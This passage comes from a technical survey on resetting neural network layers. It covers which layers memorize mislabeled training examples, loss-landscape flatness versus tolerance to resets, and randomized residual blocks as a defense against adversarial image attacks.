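Resetting layers can also help locate specific things a network has learned, such as individual training examples it has memorized. A network has memorized an example if it gets the answer right by remembering that example rather than by applying a pattern it learned from others. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on which parts of a network memorize examples. Two studies that rewound single layers came to opposite conclusions.

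### Scoring clean and mislabeled images separately

Researchers can't easily tell which ordinary examples a network has memorized, so they create examples that it can only learn by memorizing. They give a fraction of the training images wrong labels, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and train the network until it reproduces nearly every label, right or wrong. Nothing in the photograph suggests a dog, so the network has to memorize the label.

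The experimenter then rewinds one layer and measures accuracy separately on the training images with correct labels and on those with wrong labels. For the mislabeled images, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the wrong label used in training.

Suppose 10% of the images are mislabeled. Rewinding layer A leaves 98% accuracy on the clean images and 40% on the mislabeled ones, while rewinding layer B leaves 92.2% on both. The overall training accuracy is the same, because 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40 = 92.2. Only the separate scores show that layer A matters more for the memorized images than for the clean ones.

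Another measure is how often the altered network gives mislabeled images their *true* labels. If this rises, the network has gone back to using general patterns; otherwise, the reset may just have made its answers worse.

### Evidence that the last layers memorize

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network), VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In their main experiments, they randomly reassigned the labels of half the training images. They measured how easily a linear rule could separate each layer's outputs by class. At the end of training, the mislabeled images were easy to separate by their wrong labels only in the last few layers. In earlier layers, these images still clustered by their true class.

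The networks learned general patterns first. Partway through training, they predicted the true labels for many mislabeled images, and only later switched to the wrong ones. Test accuracy peaked early, then fell as the networks memorized the wrong labels. If the last layers were responsible for this memorization, resetting their weights to those from an earlier epoch should restore some of the lost accuracy.

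Rewinding only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its peak, while rewinding an early layer gave no such recovery. Rewinding the last layer of AlexNet recovered a significant fraction of the lost accuracy, as did rewinding the last two layers of ResNet-18. ResNet-18 did best when its last layer was rewound to its initial weights. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that memorization occurs mostly in the deeper layers.

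However, three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer in VGG-16, and they kept their final weights throughout the experiment. They have about 19 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the rewound layer. Perhaps they store little about the mislabeled images, or perhaps they store a lot that affects the output only when they receive the right inputs from the layer below. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

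It also scored the rewound networks on the whole training set and the test set, but not separately on clean and mislabeled images. The recovery in test accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many wrong labels the network still remembered.

### Evidence that they don't

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used separate scores in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), usually with 10% of the labels wrong. They grouped the layers of the two larger networks by stage or block.

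Resetting individual final layers to their weights from earlier in training had little effect on the trained network's accuracy on the mislabeled images, even when those weights came from before the network had memorized the wrong labels. During training, accuracy on these images stayed below 20% until epoch 30 of 50.

When rewinding a layer reduced accuracy on mislabeled images, it also tended to reduce accuracy on clean ones. Such a layer is critical to the network in general, so the result doesn't show that it specifically stores memorized examples.

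The critical layers also varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third stage mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The fourth stage is the last one before the classifier, so the MNIST result is closer to what Stephenson and colleagues found.

Maini and colleagues also compared the gradients from mislabeled and clean images during training. The mislabeled images made up only a tenth of the data, but throughout the network they contributed about as much to the gradients as all the clean images together. No layer received much more from the mislabeled images than from the clean ones.

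### Retraining the reset layer on clean images

Rewinding has a weakness as a way to locate memories. If a layer is critical for both groups of images, resetting it damages the network's answers in general, and any memories in other layers may no longer reach the output. Maini and colleagues therefore added a second test, which repairs the reset layer without showing it the mislabeled images:

1. Train the network on the clean and mislabeled images together until it fits both.
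2. Return one layer to its weights from checkpoint 0.
3. Freeze the weights of every other layer.
4. Train the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on the clean images only.
5. Measure how often the network gives the mislabeled images their wrong labels.

Unlike the ordinary reset test, this one measures accuracy after the reset layer has been retrained. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabeled images, measured against their wrong labels, returned to nearly 100%. The retrained layer had seen none of those images since its reset, so the frozen layers must have contained the necessary information.

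This can happen with the final layer, for example, if the frozen layers turn the mislabeled photograph of a cat into almost the same list of numbers as a typical photograph of a dog. The new final layer learns from clean photographs to label such numbers "dog", so it labels the cat "dog" too.

If retraining the reset layer on clean images brings back the wrong labels, the other layers contain enough information to produce them. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. The reset layer may have stored something essential, but many different weights for that layer could fit the clean images, and retraining may have ended at ones that don't work with the memories in the frozen layers.

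This happened with layer 5 of the ResNet-9 trained on MNIST. During retraining on clean images alone, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% but ended below 10%. Since the retraining used no mislabeled images, the other layers must have contained much of the information needed to reach 70%. The low final accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the memories had been in layer 5.

Maini and colleagues explain this limit clearly, but in an appendix they describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorizing mislabeled images, a claim the retraining test can't establish.

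If a network still recalls memorized examples after a layer is reset, it can do without that layer's memories of them. The layer may still have stored some, because another layer may contain the same information.

Maini and colleagues repeated the test on correctly labeled unusual images, which networks often get wrong unless they have trained on them. Whichever layer they retrained on typical images alone, the network reached high accuracy on the unusual ones. This is weaker evidence than the result for wrong labels, since the network might recognize some unusual images from general patterns.

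### Counting neurons instead of layers

Even if no single layer stores the memorized examples, memorization might still depend on a few units spread over many layers. To test this, Maini and colleagues searched a ResNet-9 for the unit that mattered most to its answer on one image, set that unit's output to zero, and repeated the process until the answer changed. A unit was a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a whole channel. The search favored units whose removal did little harm to the network's predictions on other images.

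Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a clean one. Fewer than ten units were enough for more than 90% of the mislabeled images. The units were spread over several layers in much the same way for both groups.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons is responsible for memorizing each example. But the wrong label may have only a small lead over the true one, so that removing a few neurons overturns it even if many others also support it. Comparing clean and mislabeled images with equal leads would help distinguish the two explanations.

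They also showed that training can force memories into chosen units. In their method, "example-tied dropout", some units are always active, while others are active only for particular training images. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off the second group. Accuracy on the mislabeled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the clean training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network now misclassified images that were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training confines memories in this way.

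### Twelve language tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024) applied these methods to language models in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* They fine-tuned four 12-layer Transformers, including BERT and a small Pythia model, on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels.

They located memorization in four ways:

- **Retraining:** They returned layers to their pretrained weights from before fine-tuning, rather than to random ones, and trained them on clean examples only.
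- **Swapping:** They replaced layers with those of a twin model, fine-tuned with the same random seed but with correct labels throughout.
- **Gradients:** They measured which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- **Probing:** They trained a small classifier on each layer's output to tell mislabeled examples from clean ones, and looked for layers where it improved.

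Before relying on these methods, Dankers and Titov tested them on models where they knew which layers had learned the wrong labels. Training on one task could change the whole model, but training on the task with wrong labels could change only two layers, at the bottom, middle or top. A method succeeded if it ranked one of those two layers highest, which a random guess would do 17% of the time. Retraining and swapping almost always succeeded, while gradients and probing succeeded only a little over 60% of the time.

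Dankers and Titov point out that the good results for retraining and swapping may overstate how well these methods work, because the control models confined memorization to whole layers, which is what the methods are designed to detect. The weak result for gradients is a reason to give less weight to Maini and colleagues' gradient comparison, although they measured gradients differently.

In the real models, no single layer stored the memorized examples. For most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer had less than 15% of the effect of changing all twelve. On the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, completely removing the memorized examples required changing seven to ten layers at once. So a layer can look redundant on its own even if memorization depends on many layers together, much as a network can tolerate resetting one layer but fail when several are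 reset together.

Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. To find out why, Dankers and Titov tracked each mislabeled example through the model and found that it moved gradually from its true class towards its assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the twin model stopped this movement on every task. Most of the shift happened before the top six layers, and replacing those stopped it on only a few tasks.

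Later layers played a larger part in memorization on tasks where the model generalized better. This trend could also explain why the critical stage of ResNet-50 was later on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is harder. But it can't explain why the two image studies disagree. Networks usually generalize better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, so Maini and colleagues should have found memorization later in the network than Stephenson and colleagues did, but they found it earlier.

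### What could reconcile the two image studies

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, Vision Transformer |
| Datasets for rewinding | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Labels changed | 50% in the main experiments | Usually 10% |
| New label can be correct by chance | Yes | No |
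| Training | Adam, up to 1,000 epochs | Stochastic gradient descent, 50 epochs |
| Scores after rewinding | Whole training set and test set | Clean and mislabeled training images |

The rule for choosing new labels probably matters little. Stephenson and colleagues allowed a new label to match the correct one, because if new labels were always wrong, the label "dog" would reveal that the picture does not show a dog. But ruling out one of ten classes raises the accuracy of a random guess only from 10% to 11%.

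The choice of scores could matter much more, because a network can regain test accuracy without losing its memorized examples. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) studied this kind of recovery in several image networks trained with 20% to 100% of the labels shuffled. They built simple classifiers that each used only the output of one hidden layer. Although these classifiers also relied on the corrupted labels, in most networks at least one of them classified new images more accurately than the network did.

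Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the weights of the final layer with those of a linear classifier of this kind. In many cases, this raised test accuracy without further training. The hidden layers had kept useful information about the true classes, but the original final layer did not use it. Rewinding a late layer could restore test accuracy for the same reason, even if the network stores the memorized examples in other layers.

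Some of this useful information is present before training. The classifiers did better than chance even on untrained networks, presumably because the layers act as random projections. When many labels were wrong, classifiers on some early layers of the untrained ResNet-18 had higher test accuracy than the network itself ever reached during training.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar sequence in Transformers trained on reasoning problems, some of which were labeled with wrong answers. On one task, the correct answer could be read from the second layer for about 50% of the memorized problems, and the wrong answer for only about 10%. The wrong answer emerged mainly in the final layer. The models seemed to compute the correct answer first and then use those intermediate results to recall the wrong one, so the final layer would need the earlier layers to produce the memorized answer.

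The results also depend on whether researchers measure the total memorization up to a layer or the amount that layer adds. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) measured both in self-supervised image networks. Its memorization score, which runs from 0 to 1, reflects how much more consistently a network represents altered versions of an image if it was trained on that image. In a ResNet-9, the score rose from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth, but each convolutional layer after the first added about the same amount, around 0.03.

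The totals suggest that memorization happens in the late layers, although the increments suggest that it is spread throughout the network. The separability that Stephenson and colleagues measured is a total, because a layer's output depends on all the layers before it. But steady accumulation wouldn't explain the abrupt change they saw in the last layers.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that early layers are involved too. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong and edited one layer at a time. They found the directions of change in the layer's weights that most affected the network's outputs, averaged over many images, and kept only the part of the weights along those directions. This should preserve patterns that many images share and mostly remove details that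 matter to only one image.

Editing the first layer in this way lowered accuracy on the mislabeled images more than on the clean ones, and the network gave more of the mislabeled images their true labels. Editing the next-to-last convolutional layer had a similar effect, but it separated the two groups clearly only when the calculation used clean images alone. In another network, which had memorized 500 images of random noise, editing the first layer left accuracy near its maximum on real photographs but below 30% on the noise. Editing the final layer didn't separate the two groups. Bernstein and colleagues describe memorization as "both diffuse and localizable".

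None of these studies settles the original dispute, because they use other networks or other ways of changing a layer. A more direct test would repeat the VGG-16 experiment with both 10% and 50% wrong labels, and score the mislabeled images separately after each rewind. If test accuracy recovered while the network still gave those images their wrong labels, the two papers would have measured different things. If the network stopped giving the wrong labels at 50% but not at 10%, the amount of mislabeled data would be the more likely explanation for the disagreement.

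### Memorized text

Researchers similarly disagree about which layers are involved when language models repeat training text word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that some studies emphasize early layers, while another reduced repetition by switching off attention in the highest layers. It attributes this difference to models using different forms of memorization, which rely on different layers.

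In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight's changes during training helped Pythia models learn particular passages. These contributions were spread throughout the model but strongest in the lower layers. Setting a very small set of the most influential weights to zero stopped Pythia-1B from repeating nearly all of the passages, with little effect on other text. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head could be enough to stop the repetition.

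Memorization is much more concentrated in this result than in those for wrong labels. But a single wrong token ends an exact repetition, whereas a mislabeled image requires only one answer. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to image networks or to training with wrong labels.

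## What a harmless reset shows about robustness to weight changes

A network that keeps its accuracy when one layer's weights are replaced with random numbers tolerates that particular change, but it may not tolerate weight changes in general. Re-initialization moves the layer's weights in only one direction and by one distance. The same network may fail after a much smaller move in another direction.

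### One large step or many small ones

Research on small weight changes usually treats the loss as a landscape, with the weights as the position and the loss as the height. Training ends near a minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss rises gently in every direction around it, and sharp if it rises steeply in at least one. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

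Zhang and colleagues note that flatness concerns small, local changes, whereas a reset can take a layer far from its trained weights. A network with only two weights is enough to show that neither property implies the other. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) use the loss

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (1 - w_1w_2)^2$$

Here each weight stands for a layer, and the network should output 1. Every pair of weights with a product of 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The table compares two made-up training runs in which gradient descent with very small steps leads from the starting weights to the trained ones.

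| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | (−4.58, 11) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Trained weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | (0.1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| Sharpness | 200 | 4 |
| Loss after a step of 0.1 in the steepest direction | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Loss after resetting $w_2$ | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Network A tolerates the reset of $w_2$, a step of length 1, but a step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction ruins it. Network B has the flattest minimum that this loss allows, yet resetting $w_2$ removes most of what it learned.

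Rescaling also shows that the loss after a reset doesn't determine the sharpness. If we multiply the starting and trained values of $w_1$ in network A by 10 and divide those of $w_2$ by 10, the trained weights become (1, 1) and the sharpness falls from 200 to 4. Resetting $w_2$ now changes it from 1 to 1.1, and the loss is still 0.01.

Flatness can be a poor guide to robustness. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) examines a measure of last-layer flatness and finds that a valid limit on curvature doesn't by itself guarantee robustness. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel out, but each can still be steep. In one case, a guarantee that ignored these slopes underestimated a rise in the loss by a factor of more than 210.

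### Safe and dangerous directions

Large language models tolerate weight changes in most directions but not all. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models in random directions. The models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. But when they searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

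The flat region depends partly on the scoring. When Chen and colleagues scored models by the probabilities of the answers instead of counting right and wrong answers, the loss changed smoothly. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flat region, because models inside it often worded their solutions differently and still reached the correct answer.

Moving the weights in a given direction can also harm one ability and spare another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests for ten steps. As the weights moved in the direction of that change, the model's safety score fell quickly, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held steady.

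Adilova and colleagues took pairs of trained networks and moved one layer of the first towards the corresponding layer of the second. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging any one layer of the two networks caused no significant rise in loss, although averaging all the layers did. Replacing a layer completely raised the loss for some layers, but moving those layers the same distance in random directions did not. These were the layers that Zhang and colleagues had found critical, so a critical layer can still tolerate most changes.

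Another experiment by Adilova and colleagues may help explain why re-initialization and re-randomization give such different results on MNIST. They trained two fully connected networks for 50 epochs and collected 102 sets of weights, presumably the starting weights and 50 later checkpoints for each network. They then added noise to one layer at a time, either within the space spanned by these sets of weights or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular noise did serious damage in every layer. Noise within the space damaged the first layer, but it had less effect in deeper layers and almost none in the last.

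If the 102 sets include the starting weights, re-initializing a layer moves it within this space. New random weights would lie almost entirely outside it, because 102 directions are a tiny fraction of those available to a layer with thousands of weights. This matches the results for fully connected networks, whose upper layers tolerate their starting weights but not new ones. The match is only suggestive, because the noise pointed in random directions within the space, not towards the starting weights. Random changes to single layers of the ResNet-18 must also have been mostly perpendicular to its training path, yet they did little harm, so the pattern may not hold for other architectures.

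### A first-order account

A simple approximation predicts what resets should do if the changes in different layers don't interact. Let $\Delta_l = \theta_l^T - \theta_l^0$ be the change that training made to layer $l$, and let $J_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's weights, taken at the start of training. Treating the outputs as a linear function of the weights gives

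$$f(\theta^T) \approx f(\theta^0) + \sum_l J_l\Delta_l$$

Re-initializing one layer, or a group $S$ of layers, removes the corresponding terms:

$$f_{\text{reset } S} \approx f(\theta^T) - \sum_{l \in S} J_l\Delta_l$$

A single reset can therefore be harmless even if every layer contributed, while the losses from several resets add up until the answer changes.

The approximation also predicts that the position of the reset layers matters only through the size of their contributions. This prediction is easier to refute. It fits poorly with the finding that networks tolerate resets of alternate layers better than resets of many neighboring ones, although those experiments did not measure the contributions.

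The other prediction concerns complementary resets. If one copy of the network has the layers in $S$ reset and another copy has all the remaining layers reset, each term survives in exactly one copy. Therefore

$$f_{\text{reset } S} + f_{\text{reset the rest}} \approx f(\theta^0) + f(\theta^T)$$

In the 5 × 256 network on MNIST, resetting the first layer does serious damage, and so does resetting the five layers above it. If there were only two digits and the untrained network scored them about equally, then under the approximation the two damaged networks could not both fail on the same image. With ten digits, both can fail if they give their highest scores to different wrong digits. But adding the scores of the two damaged networks and subtracting those of the untrained one should then recover the right answers. If it doesn't, interactions between the layers must be important.

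Network B shows how large such interactions can be. Its output is $w_1w_2$, so the exact result of training is

$$(w_1^0 + \Delta_1)(w_2^0 + \Delta_2) = w_1^0w_2^0 + w_2^0\Delta_1 + w_1^0\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2$$

With starting weights of 0.1 and changes of 0.9, these terms are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The first-order account leaves out the 0.81, so it predicts a trained output of 0.19 instead of 1. It also predicts that resetting $w_2$ lowers the output by 0.09. The actual drop is 0.90, because the reset also removes the shared 0.81 term.

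The approximation works best when each layer's change is small compared with its starting weights, as in extremely wide networks. Zhang and colleagues also saw weights move little in some layers, but they caution that layers in practical networks behave too differently for this description to fit them all. The approximation is especially doubtful for re-randomization, because newly drawn random weights are usually much farther from the starting weights than the trained weights are.

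Single resets are easier to predict from derivatives taken at the trained weights. In a deep network without nonlinearities, the output is linear in any one layer's weights while the others stay fixed. Adilova and colleagues use this to prove that the squared loss is convex along a line that changes only one layer. So if both ends of the line have a low loss, every point between them does too. The proof doesn't cover changes to several layers at once, because the layers' weights are multiplied together. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks, where the path back to the starting weights sometimes crosses a loss barrier.

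### Four explanations for the same result

A harmless reset has at least four possible explanations:

- **Unused:** later layers ignore what the layer adds.
- **Starting weights suffice:** later layers use the layer's output, but its untrained weights produce a good enough version.
- **Bypassed:** a skip connection carries most of the information around the layer.
- **Compensation:** other layers supply what the reset layer no longer does.

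For each pair of explanations, a further comparison can help decide between them.

| Explanations | Comparison | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Unused or starting weights suffice | Give the layer fresh random weights | Harmless if unused, harmful if the network relies on the starting weights |
| Unused or bypassed | Make the fresh weights several times larger | Harmless if unused, increasingly harmful if bypassed |
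| Unused or compensation | Also reset the layers that might be compensating | No extra damage if unused, extra damage if they were compensating |
| Starting weights suffice or bypassed | Delete the layer but keep the skip connection | Harmful if the network relies on the starting weights, nearly harmless if bypassed |
| Starting weights suffice or compensation | Compare activity with the intact network, layer by layer | Small differences throughout if the starting weights suffice, differences that shrink in later layers if those compensate |
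| Bypassed or compensation | Hold later blocks' contributions at their values in the intact network | No extra damage if bypassed, extra damage if those blocks were compensating |

The last two comparisons detect compensation only when later layers change their response. If another layer was already supplying the same information before the reset, only resetting both layers would reveal this redundancy.

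The 3 × 256 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST does use its upper layers, because giving any of them new random weights reduces the network to guessing. Their starting weights are good enough when the other layers keep their trained weights. Many residual blocks tolerate both new random weights and deletion, which fits the skip-connection explanation. Sun, Pickett and colleagues suggest that skip connections may also lead the middle layers of a Transformer to represent information in a common way. A later layer could then use an earlier layer's output even when the layer between them is missing, whereas nothing encourages a common representation in a plain stack of layers.

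More than one explanation can apply to the same block. A skip connection may limit the damage from a reset, while similar blocks nearby make up for part of what was lost.

### Tolerance and recovery

The basic test measures only whether a network tolerates a reset, meaning that it still performs well without further training. Recovery, where further training restores the network's performance, is a separate property that this test doesn't measure.

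Alex Flint's definition of an "optimizing system" in *The ground of optimization* (2020) helps separate the two. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even after a disturbance. Flint's definition is one proposal among others, and *Defining optimization* notes that the field has no accepted formal definition.

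One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result. But this program recovers only from changes to the estimate, not from arbitrary changes to its code.

A trained network under evaluation doesn't have this tendency, because its weights are fixed. A reset layer stays random however many images the network classifies. Flint gives a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system. The network together with its training algorithm and data is a better candidate for an optimizing system, because gradient descent can change the reset layer until the loss is low again.

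Vlaar and Frankle tested this kind of recovery by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, returning one of its four convolutional blocks to its random starting state, and training the whole network again as usual. The network recovered almost completely whichever block they reset, with a final test accuracy between 90.97% and 92.35%, compared with 92.2% for a network trained once from scratch.

But the same training also brings an entirely random network to 92.2%, so this recovery is weak evidence of how much of the earlier solution survived the reset. Three of the four networks ended slightly below the one trained from scratch. The number of training steps needed to regain a given accuracy would be a better measure.

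### Random blocks as a defense against altered images

Robustness to altered inputs is also a separate property. Zhang and colleagues tested whether tolerance to resets could protect a network from adversarial attacks. They prepared four sets of random weights for each residual block of a trained ResNet. For every evaluation, they picked one or more stages at random and replaced the weights of one block in each with one of that block's random sets. They expected this to reduce accuracy only slightly while making the network's response harder for an attacker to predict.

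They tried a weak attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step, and a strong one, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two networks with four blocks per stage.

| Network | Blocks replaced | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 0 | 91.05 | 12.75 | 0.33 |
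| Two stages | 1 | 89.45 | 69.85 | 6.71 |
| Two stages | 2 | 87.70 | 71.18 | 9.65 |
| Four stages | 0 | 90.08 | 8.45 | 0.00 |
| Four stages | 1 | 89.64 | 62.76 | 2.60 |
| Four stages | 2 | 89.13 | 67.20 | 3.56 |
| Four stages | 4 | 88.24 | 69.09 | 5.60 |

Replacing blocks raised accuracy under the weak attack from 12.75% to about 70%, but accuracy under the strong attack stayed below 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't a sufficient defense, and warn that an attack designed for randomized networks might defeat it completely. With one block replaced, the two-stage network has only 32 possible versions (two stages, four blocks in each and four sets of weights per block). An attacker who knew the weights could look for a change to the image that makes most of these versions misclassify it.

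The defense also has a built-in conflict between resisting attacks and staying accurate on unaltered images. cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) explains that randomly altering the input can't protect a classifier that responds in the same way to every random choice. The same reasoning applies to random blocks. If swapping a block didn't change the network's behavior, it wouldn't hinder an attacker either. In both networks, replacing more blocks improved accuracy under attack but reduced it on unaltered images.

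Random weights may work better when the network trains with them. *Adversarial robustness through random weight sampling* adds a block of random weights whose mean and spread adjust within limits during training. The paper reports that this improved a ResNet-18's accuracy by 25.87% under AutoAttack, a tougher test. That benefit comes from training the network with randomness, so it isn't evidence that a network resists attacks just because it tolerates resets.

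Some links between weight changes and input changes do exist. Chen and colleagues point out that a change $\delta_W$ to the first layer's weights $W$ affects the layer's output in the same way as a change $\delta_x$ to the input whenever

$$W\delta_x = \delta_W x$$

If $W$ can produce every possible output, such a $\delta_x$ always exists. So if a change to the first layer's weights is damaging, a corresponding change to the input is damaging too, although the equation doesn't guarantee that the input change is small.

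Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, changed the weights of adversarially trained networks and measured the loss on attacked images. Networks whose loss rose less also tended to resist attacks better on new images. The reset test could also be run on attacked images, since a layer that is robust on ordinary images might well be critical on attacked ones.
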